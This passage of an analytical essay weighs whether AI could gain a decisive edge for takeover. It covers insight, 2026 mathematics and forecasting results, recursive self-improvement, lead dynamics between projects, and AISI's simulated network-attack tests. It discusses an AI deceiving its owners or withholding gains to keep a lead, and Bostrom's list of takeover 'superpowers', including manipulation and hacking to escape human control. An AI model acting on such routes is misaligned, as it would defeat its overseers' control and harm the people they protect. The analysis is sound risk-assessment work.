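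The other standard example is general relativity, which ten thousand average physicists would probably never have found. Einstein had to use a physical idea to choose his mathematics and then test the idea with that mathematics, so two people with half the theory each might not have recognised what they had. But he had help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician who introduced him to the geometry he needed, and David Hilbert arrived at nearly the same equations in November 1915. And a government that wanted the theory would have hired Einstein, not ten thousand average physicists. An AI therefore has an advantage in insight over institutions only if it surpasses the best people they could hire.

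Institutions can also build AI with abilities that no one they could hire has. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. From then on, a company could use a program to play Go far better than any of its employees could. Institutions could gain other kinds of insight in the same way, if they control the AI that has them.

### Knowledge that accumulates

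Grace doubts that individual insight explains much of human power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes this to discoveries that Alice and everyone after her passed on, and to banks, the internet and other systems that help strangers work together. Grace thinks that without such help, human-level intelligence achieves almost nothing, perhaps a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes.

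Someone twice as clever as anyone else would therefore not have technology twice as good, because one person adds very little to technology and doubling that contribution would still leave it very small. Grace argues that something slightly more capable than one person falls short of the Manhattan Project's hundred thousand workers by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

This is a strong objection to takeover by a single, slightly superhuman AI. It is weaker against more capable systems, or many of them, because an AI would not start where Alice did. Developers train AI systems on much of what people have written. Grace accepts this and guesses that AI will draw on humanity's knowledge better than people do, although some of that knowledge isn't in any text. A factory's machines, for example, contain ideas that their owner may be unable to explain. An AI might also benefit from having read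 so widely, because a human specialist can read only a small part of the literature and may never learn that another field has already solved part of their problem.

Grace allows for an exception where progress depends on a few outstanding people and not many are working on the problem. There, one mind may get far ahead of humanity. Pure mathematics fits these conditions much better than building a bomb does.

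### Headroom

An AI can greatly outperform people only at tasks that leave room for improvement, which Grace calls headroom. Noughts and crosses has none, because two careful players always draw. Grace guesses that existing forks are already 95 per cent as good as they can be, which would leave very little headroom.

Chaos limits how much prediction can improve. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements keep growing. If they double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days (2^10 ≈ 1,000). Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

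Computational complexity is another limit. If a planner has to examine every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more choices. A cleverer method may not need to examine them all, but mathematicians can sometimes show that no such method exists. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a good approximate method people already have is as hard as solving problems that almost certainly have no efficient solution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by one of its models in October. If the proof is correct, AI can probably do little better than people at these problems.

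Experts can also misjudge where the limits are. In the same month OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on the speed of algorithms. Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. In November the company claimed to have found how much faster computers could multiply two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, a basic operation in computing. The best method known in 2024 needed a number of steps that grew roughly as *n*^2.37. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a method with an exponent of 2.25 and a proof that no lower exponent is possible. For *n* = 10,000 the new method would be about three times faster, other things being equal.

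In a contest, headroom depends on the opponent, and a small edge may be enough to win. A player who wins 55 per cent of games against a rival will win a match of 101 games about 84 per cent of the time, and a match of 1,001 games about 99.9 per cent of the time. Trading is somewhat like this, because a firm can repeat a slightly favourable bet thousands of times, but coup plotters usually get only one attempt. Grace adds that winning a contest creates nothing new, though someone attempting a takeover would be content to win what already exists. Grace also points out that both sides can improve together, as when superb AI prosecutors face equally good AI defence lawyers.

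### Mathematics

Mathematicians can say exactly when someone has solved a problem, and often know who tried before. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models that relies on this. Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of more than 1,200 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 that he considered significant and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

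Of the five models tested, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, one by finding a counterexample for $218 and the other with a proof for $247. It solved three more in less systematic attempts with larger budgets, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The test probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. An earlier AI proof of another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

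Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved before this test provide little evidence of whether it can outdo a whole field. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that these problems were obscure and forgotten, and that slight changes to known techniques were enough to solve them. Most of the 68 problems in this test, by contrast, had received much attention for decades. Specialists had failed to solve any of the 68, and Astra solved two.

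That result soon looked out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. The manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, came from a model the company had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful consumer service. Almost all of the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to the company's account in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If so, large numbers of copies working together can't explain them. The model often failed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems,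 or roughly 11 for each group of results.

The most famous result also depended on the number of agents. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It took about 88 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, and used about 10,000 cooperating agents, according to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*. If all of them ran throughout, that is about a hundred years of agent time. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies.

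Mathematicians have not finished checking these results. OpenAI withdrew three of the October papers within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the papers to be correct or correctable, but thinks some proofs without Lean versions may contain serious errors. A Lean proof guarantees only the statement written in Lean, so a person still has to confirm that it is the right one. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

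Unique Games is a clear case of a problem that a field had tried and failed to solve. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. The AI's proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after its release Aaronson thought that nobody yet understood it. People were still making progress, however. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone of their own.

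But a field's failure doesn't show that no group of people could have succeeded. In November, five physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. They accepted it by checking the Lean version, and said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page text. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. On that view, AI supplied extremely scarce labour rather than ideas beyond human reach. No government has put a hundred thousand people on a theorem, so nobody knows what such an effort could achieve.

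The distinction matters less for takeover than for the history of mathematics, because an AI that finds in days what would take people decades has a large advantage while it keeps the result to itself. But it may not be able to keep that advantage for long. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of the same conjecture, which Leslie Valiant formulated in 1979.

### Forecasting

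On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had predicted what would happen over the coming months, including the price of oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres. AI systems came first, second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his program. However, the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and they compete as individuals.

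Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the Cup, had made a fairer comparison in the spring. It combined the predictions of ten professional forecasters into one team forecast and compared it with the combined forecast of a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In mid-2025 they had won by 20. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. So in the spring, a small group of people could still match the best AI forecasters.

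Metaculus also varied the number of bots in the team, which is close to a direct test of whether adding average thinkers improves a group's judgment. The best bot alone lost to the professionals by about 4.5 points, and teams of two to ten bots lost by about 2. With more than ten, most of that improvement disappeared because the additional bots were weaker. But the teams only averaged their forecasts, and people who talk to each other might do better.

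The AI systems also don't seem to win through deeper insight. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting AI, writes that AI generally has worse judgement than people but can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A government department could do this too if it were willing to pay for the staff.

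Forecasting may have a lot of room for improvement. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Nobody knows how much further ahead an AI could forecast before chance makes events unpredictable.

### The enzyme dispute

In biology, the evidence for superior insight is weaker still. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a huge DNA database for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They narrowed 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of these enzymes.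 The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the system for four years and found the pattern more than a year earlier. He had not published this, but he had shared key findings with Claude while using it for his work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he is concerned Anthropic may have used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic did so, and that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme itself.

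Whoever is right, this was not a problem that a whole field had tried and failed to solve. If Mestre is right, a small human team found the pattern first. If Anthropic's agents found it independently, they used a search that is easy to divide among many workers. Working for the full 21 hours, 950 agents would do about 20,000 hours of work, while Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. The agents were fast and thorough, but they probably spent far more hours on it than a scientist would have. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

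### From proofs to strategy

A takeover would depend on decisions such as whom to trust and when to act, and institutions are not especially good at making such decisions collectively. They can pool beliefs about the near future with a prediction market, in which people bet on events and the price combines what they know. Few companies use one, and Yudkowsky thinks this may be because the results embarrass overconfident managers. Institutions have no equivalent for pooling plans. An AI with superhuman strategic insight would therefore have an advantage over most institutions, but success in mathematics is only weak evidence that an AI would have such insight.

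One reason is that a model can check a proof in Lean as soon as it has written it, and try again as many times as necessary. There is no such check for a plot against a government, and a general who sees through one attempt to deceive him will be on guard against the next. A mathematician already has the necessary information in the problem and the literature, but a plotter needs to know things like whether a particular colonel will obey, which the colonel himself may not know until the day of the plot.

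Forecasting is closer to strategy, and the evidence there is less favourable to AI. A planner has to ask what would happen after each possible move. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested such conditional questions about a year earlier, and AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than the best human forecasters. Forecasters also do badly at predicting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the best of them, human and AI, gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that include Navier–Stokes. A takeover would be at least as unprecedented, so an AI planning one could misjudge its chances just as badly.

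The mathematical results weaken the old objection that language models can only repeat what people have already written. The forecaster at Telling the Future once doubted that they could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but changed his mind when they began to solve open problems. The models may be recombining known ideas, but Adamczewski and Bloom say that solutions to open problems often do that, whoever finds them. The results should also carry over to military work that is close to mathematics, such as breaking ciphers and scheduling supplies.

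The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a test that comes closer to measuring strategic skill, using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to measure the effect, then compare the results with an AI's predictions. If AI systems predicted these effects much better than teams of expert players, that would be better evidence of strategic insight than proving another theorem, although real governments are harder to predict than a game.

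## Self-improvement and a lead in technology

An AI that lacks the strategic skill for a takeover might gain it by improving itself. Institutions improve slowly because they can't redesign the minds of the people who work in them. A ministry can rewrite its rules, buy computers, hire better graduates and train its staff, but they have the same kind of brain as their predecessors a century ago, and an analyst who retires takes most of her judgement with her. An AI model is software, so its developers can change how it learns. If it became good enough at AI research, it could make such changes itself, and the improved version might find further improvements that the first had missed.

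People call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. According to a research note from METR (2026), some use the term for any feedback from better models to faster research, and others only when the feedback makes progress faster than exponential. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the term means a system designing and developing its own successor without human help, and the company says, "We are not there yet." In the loosest sense, it is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers.

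### Organisations improve themselves too

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, an old post on the forum LessWrong, argues that organisations already try to make themselves more intelligent. They hire analysts, buy software and raise money for more computers, and some pay for AI research. Many are better than any individual at the skills they need to reach their goals. Yet none has improved so fast that it left all the others behind, which suggests that the ability to self-improve is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

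The post quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, who thought organisations differed from AI because skulls limit the size of their members' brains, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. The post replies that organisations own warehouses of computers too. This answer was weak at the time because those computers could do very little general thinking. The answer is stronger now that a company can run thousands of copies of a capable model. But then the part of the company that improves is the AI, and what matters is whether the company still controls it.

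In the comments, one reader objected that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns. Another replied that diminishing returns do not rule out rapid growth. By one measure, scientific achievement relative to population has been falling since the 1890s, yet humanity has done extraordinarily well in that time. Organisations have probably failed to achieve runaway self-improvement both because new ideas keep getting harder to find, which would also hinder an AI, and because their members' brains never improve, a limit an AI could escape.

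### Can one project outrun the world?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this on a blog. Their posts later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep its improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and then emerge with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would make an investor believe this plan could work. Tools often improve each other, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and he counted only three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

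The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computer tools could help their makers build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never suggested that he would take over the world, but he had a long head start in what Hanson considered the most powerful invention of the century. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key ideas are seldom enough to make tools useful. Thousands of small insights are also needed, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

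Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A mouse makes editing a document easier, but Engelbart's engineers still had to think of the next invention with the brains they already had. An AI that was better at research would do that thinking itself. Hanson was not persuaded that AI systems would build on their successes any more than human teams with tools do.

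Yudkowsky seems right that Engelbart's failure is poor evidence about a much stronger kind of feedback. But strong feedback doesn't explain why only one project would benefit from it. Hanson's list of factors that affect how far a leader gets ahead is more useful for that question. A leader gains more if each success brings resources for the next, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It gains less if competitors share standards, discover each other's secrets, buy from each other or own shares in each other. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly than those from the first form of life, which seems to have eliminated every other. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list, so the two men mainly disagreed about how the factors would apply to AI.

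### Two projects, two months apart

A lead in technology makes takeover possible only if it amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for world domination. Whether a lead is large enough depends on what the leader can do to everyone else before they catch up, so there is no fixed threshold in months. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

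Suppose two AI projects follow the same path and the second is two months behind. At a certain point on that path, a project's AI makes its research ten times as fast. The first project gets there on 1 January and the second on 1 March. By then the first has done work that would have taken 20 months at the old pace, so its lead has grown tenfold.

The lead in months of work then stops growing, because both projects now work at the same speed. The second can do those 20 months of work in two, so it is still two months behind by the calendar. Suppose that after those 20 months of work, research speeds up to a hundred times its original pace. The first project reaches that stage on 1 March, and by 1 May it is 200 months of work ahead, but still only two months ahead by the calendar. As long as both follow the same path, the leader always has two months to use its advantage, and the acceleration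 changes only how large that advantage is.

Twenty months of work can improve AI models a lot. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, less than 20 months before Claude Opus 4.8. A company with only the older model would do much worse at programming, but the newer model would not enable its owner to defeat an army. A gap of 200 months might be enough for that, and so might a gap of 20 months between much more capable systems.

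The second project may also get help. The table shows how this would change the gap that remains once both projects work ten times as fast, assuming 30-day months.

| What the second project does | Gap in months of work at the old pace | Gap by the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no help | 20 | 60 days |
| Learns the leader's method at once, but spends a month switching to it | 12 | 36 days |
| Learns the method after a month and can use it immediately | 11 | 33 days |
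| Buys access to the leader's AI at once, which makes its research five times as fast | 4 | 12 days |
| Learns the method at once and can use it immediately | 2 | 6 days |

In the third row, for example, the leader has done ten months of work since its speed-up when the secret gets out. The second project is still one month of work short of the point where the leader sped up, so the lead is 11 months of work. Secrets can get out through staff who change jobs, published papers or theft. If the projects already share methods, the second can put what it learns to use sooner. The leader may also sell access to its AI, since AI companies earn much of their money that way.

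Wu gives the argument behind the second row, that a new method may require different equipment and a different design, so switching takes about as long as starting again. Wu replies that rivals need not copy the leader, because they can make their own discoveries, and that the leader may hit a bottleneck. If the first project stalled after ten months of work at the new speed, the second would catch up on 1 April.

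A company that wanted to keep its lead could keep its technology off the market and its research unpublished, though it would lose revenue. An AI acting against its owners' wishes could not simply make that decision, so unless it could deceive them, its lead would last only as long as they chose to protect it.

### How strong is the feedback?

In the two-project example, the size of each speed-up is an assumption. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any increase in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if

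return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

They set the first number at 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third number is about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. At that value, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

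There is almost no direct evidence for the middle number, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and when the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a later survey for the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

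This is too weak to sustain itself, but it still magnifies progress from other sources. Since 9 is six-tenths of 15, an outside improvement of one unit would lead to another 0.6 units through better AI research, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. At 15 per cent, each round would be as large as the one before, and the total would have no limit.

The true figure could be lower than 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated their gains, and research also needs chips for experiments. If salaries are a third of the cost of research, which fits one older estimate, and each input matters in proportion to its cost, making staff four times as productive raises total research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point. The figure could also be higher, because 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If all the gain came with the last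 eight points, the return over those points would be about 19 per cent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and two of them write in the METR note that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also start and then fade. Cunningham (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expects agents to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, because testing such ideas takes little computing power. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, is harder to improve because each test takes a lot of time and computing power. If two stages need equal amounts of computing power and AI eliminates that need in one of them, the total only halves, as in Amdahl's formula. It is unclear whether extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.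 *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* attempts to measure this, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the attempt as inconclusive.

### What AI already does in AI research

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. According to Mint, the figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The 26 per cent is for August, up from 1 per cent in March according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

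This figure is a share of the work, not of the progress. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also speeds up work that it does not lead, so the total effect may be larger. Anthropic based its figure for the share of work on its own records, such as messages between staff, which outsiders cannot check.

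Anthropic is more cautious about the speed-up itself. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. A month earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

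Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gets a higher figure from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024, and he calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025, which is doubtful when AI can write so many lines easily. Even if he is right, Anthropic could be right too, because researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

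Anthropic's own assessments also deserve some caution. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. This objection is fair because, in Cunningham and colleagues' model, the feedback can sustain itself while people still do part of the work.

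Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the two papers graded the agents' work and clearly rejected both results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

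The agents mainly lacked judgement. They proposed directions much like those the researchers had taken, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

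Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had done the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both took part, had already argued that AI would change the world slowly. Even so, scores this low would be hard to explain by bias alone. Cunningham and colleagues report a more favourable result from Anthropic. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. The two findings are compatible, because an agent can choose well at most single steps and still fail to notice that a six-day project is making no progress.

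### From better AI to power

Self-improvement gives an AI power over its rivals only when the AI uses what it has gained. A system that redesigned itself a thousand times on a sealed computer would not endanger anyone outside. The gains have to take the form of some other advantage, such as faster thought, cheaper copies or better strategy. It therefore makes more sense to treat self-improvement as a way for other advantages to grow than as a separate one. Anyone who bases a takeover argument on self-improvement has to specify which advantages would grow and how far.

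An AI's abilities need not all improve together. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. AI might therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics, where it can check its own answers, but much more slowly at judging people and politics.

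Broad improvement could be far more dangerous. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that once the research effort of AI systems matched that of human researchers, it could grow about 25-fold a year. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The paper argues that this would produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. If history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Forethought expects less acceleration in fields that depend on slow experiments, but governments would still have to respond to new weapons much faster than ever before. Cunningham and colleagues add that a small difference in skill between two AI companies could become a large difference in power.

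Although a company or government cannot redesign its members' minds, it can own an AI that redesigns itself, so at first the owner would have this power. To take over on its own behalf, the AI would have to withhold some of the gains from its owner, and its successors would have to share its aims. The second condition may be hard to meet. If nobody knows how to give a trained system a chosen goal, as the takeover argument claims, then an AI training its successor would have the same problem as its developers. It might solve the problem, but until it did, each improvement could create a more capable rival.

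## Hacking and persuasion

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six "cognitive superpowers" that a self-improving AI might develop and use to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, Grace's guide to the chapter on these superpowers, explains what an AI could use each one for.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
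| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and getting people to act as it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

An AI might start with only some of these abilities and use them to acquire the rest. If it were very good at AI research, for example, it could give itself social skills. Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined, so a system that hacked better than any single government might still not qualify.

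Hacking and persuasion are the two capabilities on which researchers can now compare AI with people most directly. An attack on a test network either reaches its target or fails, and an experimenter can ask for someone's opinion before and after a conversation. These trials are short enough to repeat many times, whereas researchers can't stage repeated coups to compare AI planners with generals.

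The fair comparison for an AI's hacking or persuasion is with organisations that do this work all the time, such as an intelligence service for hacking and a political party or a propaganda ministry for persuasion. Beating a lone amateur at either skill would be little evidence that an AI could take over, because lone amateurs don't threaten states.

### Simulated attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete 32 steps to take over all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this.

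Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73 per cent of the time at shorter expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. It did not finish a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure shows little about its skill with the equipment.

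A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the first model's rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, but its success on Cooling Tower makes real improvement more likely.

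AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both new models then exceeded the trend. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the new models solved nearly all of them, so this set of tasks can no longer measure how good the best models are. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that the next model in the family, Claude Mythos 5, improved only modestly on hacking benchmarks. It also mentions sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of these tests and its release caused no catastrophe.

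AISI's networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but that the tests can't show how it would do against good defences.

Leaving out defenders matters a great deal when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. But if defenders notice half of the failed attempts and then shut the attacker out for good, the chance of ever getting through is at most about 46 per cent, however many attempts the attacker makes.

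### What intelligence services already do

Twenty hours is half a working week for one specialist, and states have carried out much harder hacks. Around 2010 a computer program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service had access to the networks of nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies for months before anyone noticed.

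AI could make large-scale hacking cheaper. At $50 to $100 an hour, the rate Epoch AI used for a software engineer, a person's attack on The Last Ones would cost $1,000 to $2,000. Attacking 10,000 such networks would take 200,000 hours, or five weeks for an agency with a thousand hackers. Few countries have an agency that could spare that many. AISI allowed the models up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 10,000 attempts would use up to a trillion. That is roughly 5 per cent of what OpenAI's hardware produced in a day in autumn 2025, though a larger model would need more computing power for each token. At AISI's success rates, 3,000 to 6,000 of the attacks would succeed, provided that every network was as weak as the simulated one and the attacker was already inside.

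A large intelligence service would gain least from automating this work, since it already employs people to do it. The gain is greatest for attackers who could never hire such a staff, including criminal gangs, small states, and an AI acting for itself.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, but they don't count on that for protection against hackers. In May 2026 they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI, so the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more. They doubt that governments could keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because AI needs no scarce physical ingredient like enriched uranium, and rival states can match the best models within months. They would rather build resilience by spreading defences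 across society.

Measurements by AISI support their estimate of months. AISI tested an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and found that the model trailed the best models at hacking by 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

Mythos Preview got further the more tokens AISI let it use. Drew Breunig concluded from this that a defender has to use more tokens finding weaknesses in a system than attackers will use exploiting them (quoted in Willison 2026). That favours the makers of widely used software, because one repair protects every customer who installs it. But a defender has to find nearly every weakness, because an attacker may need only one. If a program has 100 weaknesses and its maker finds 95, an attacker with an even chance of finding each of the other five has a 97 per cent chance of finding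 at least one.

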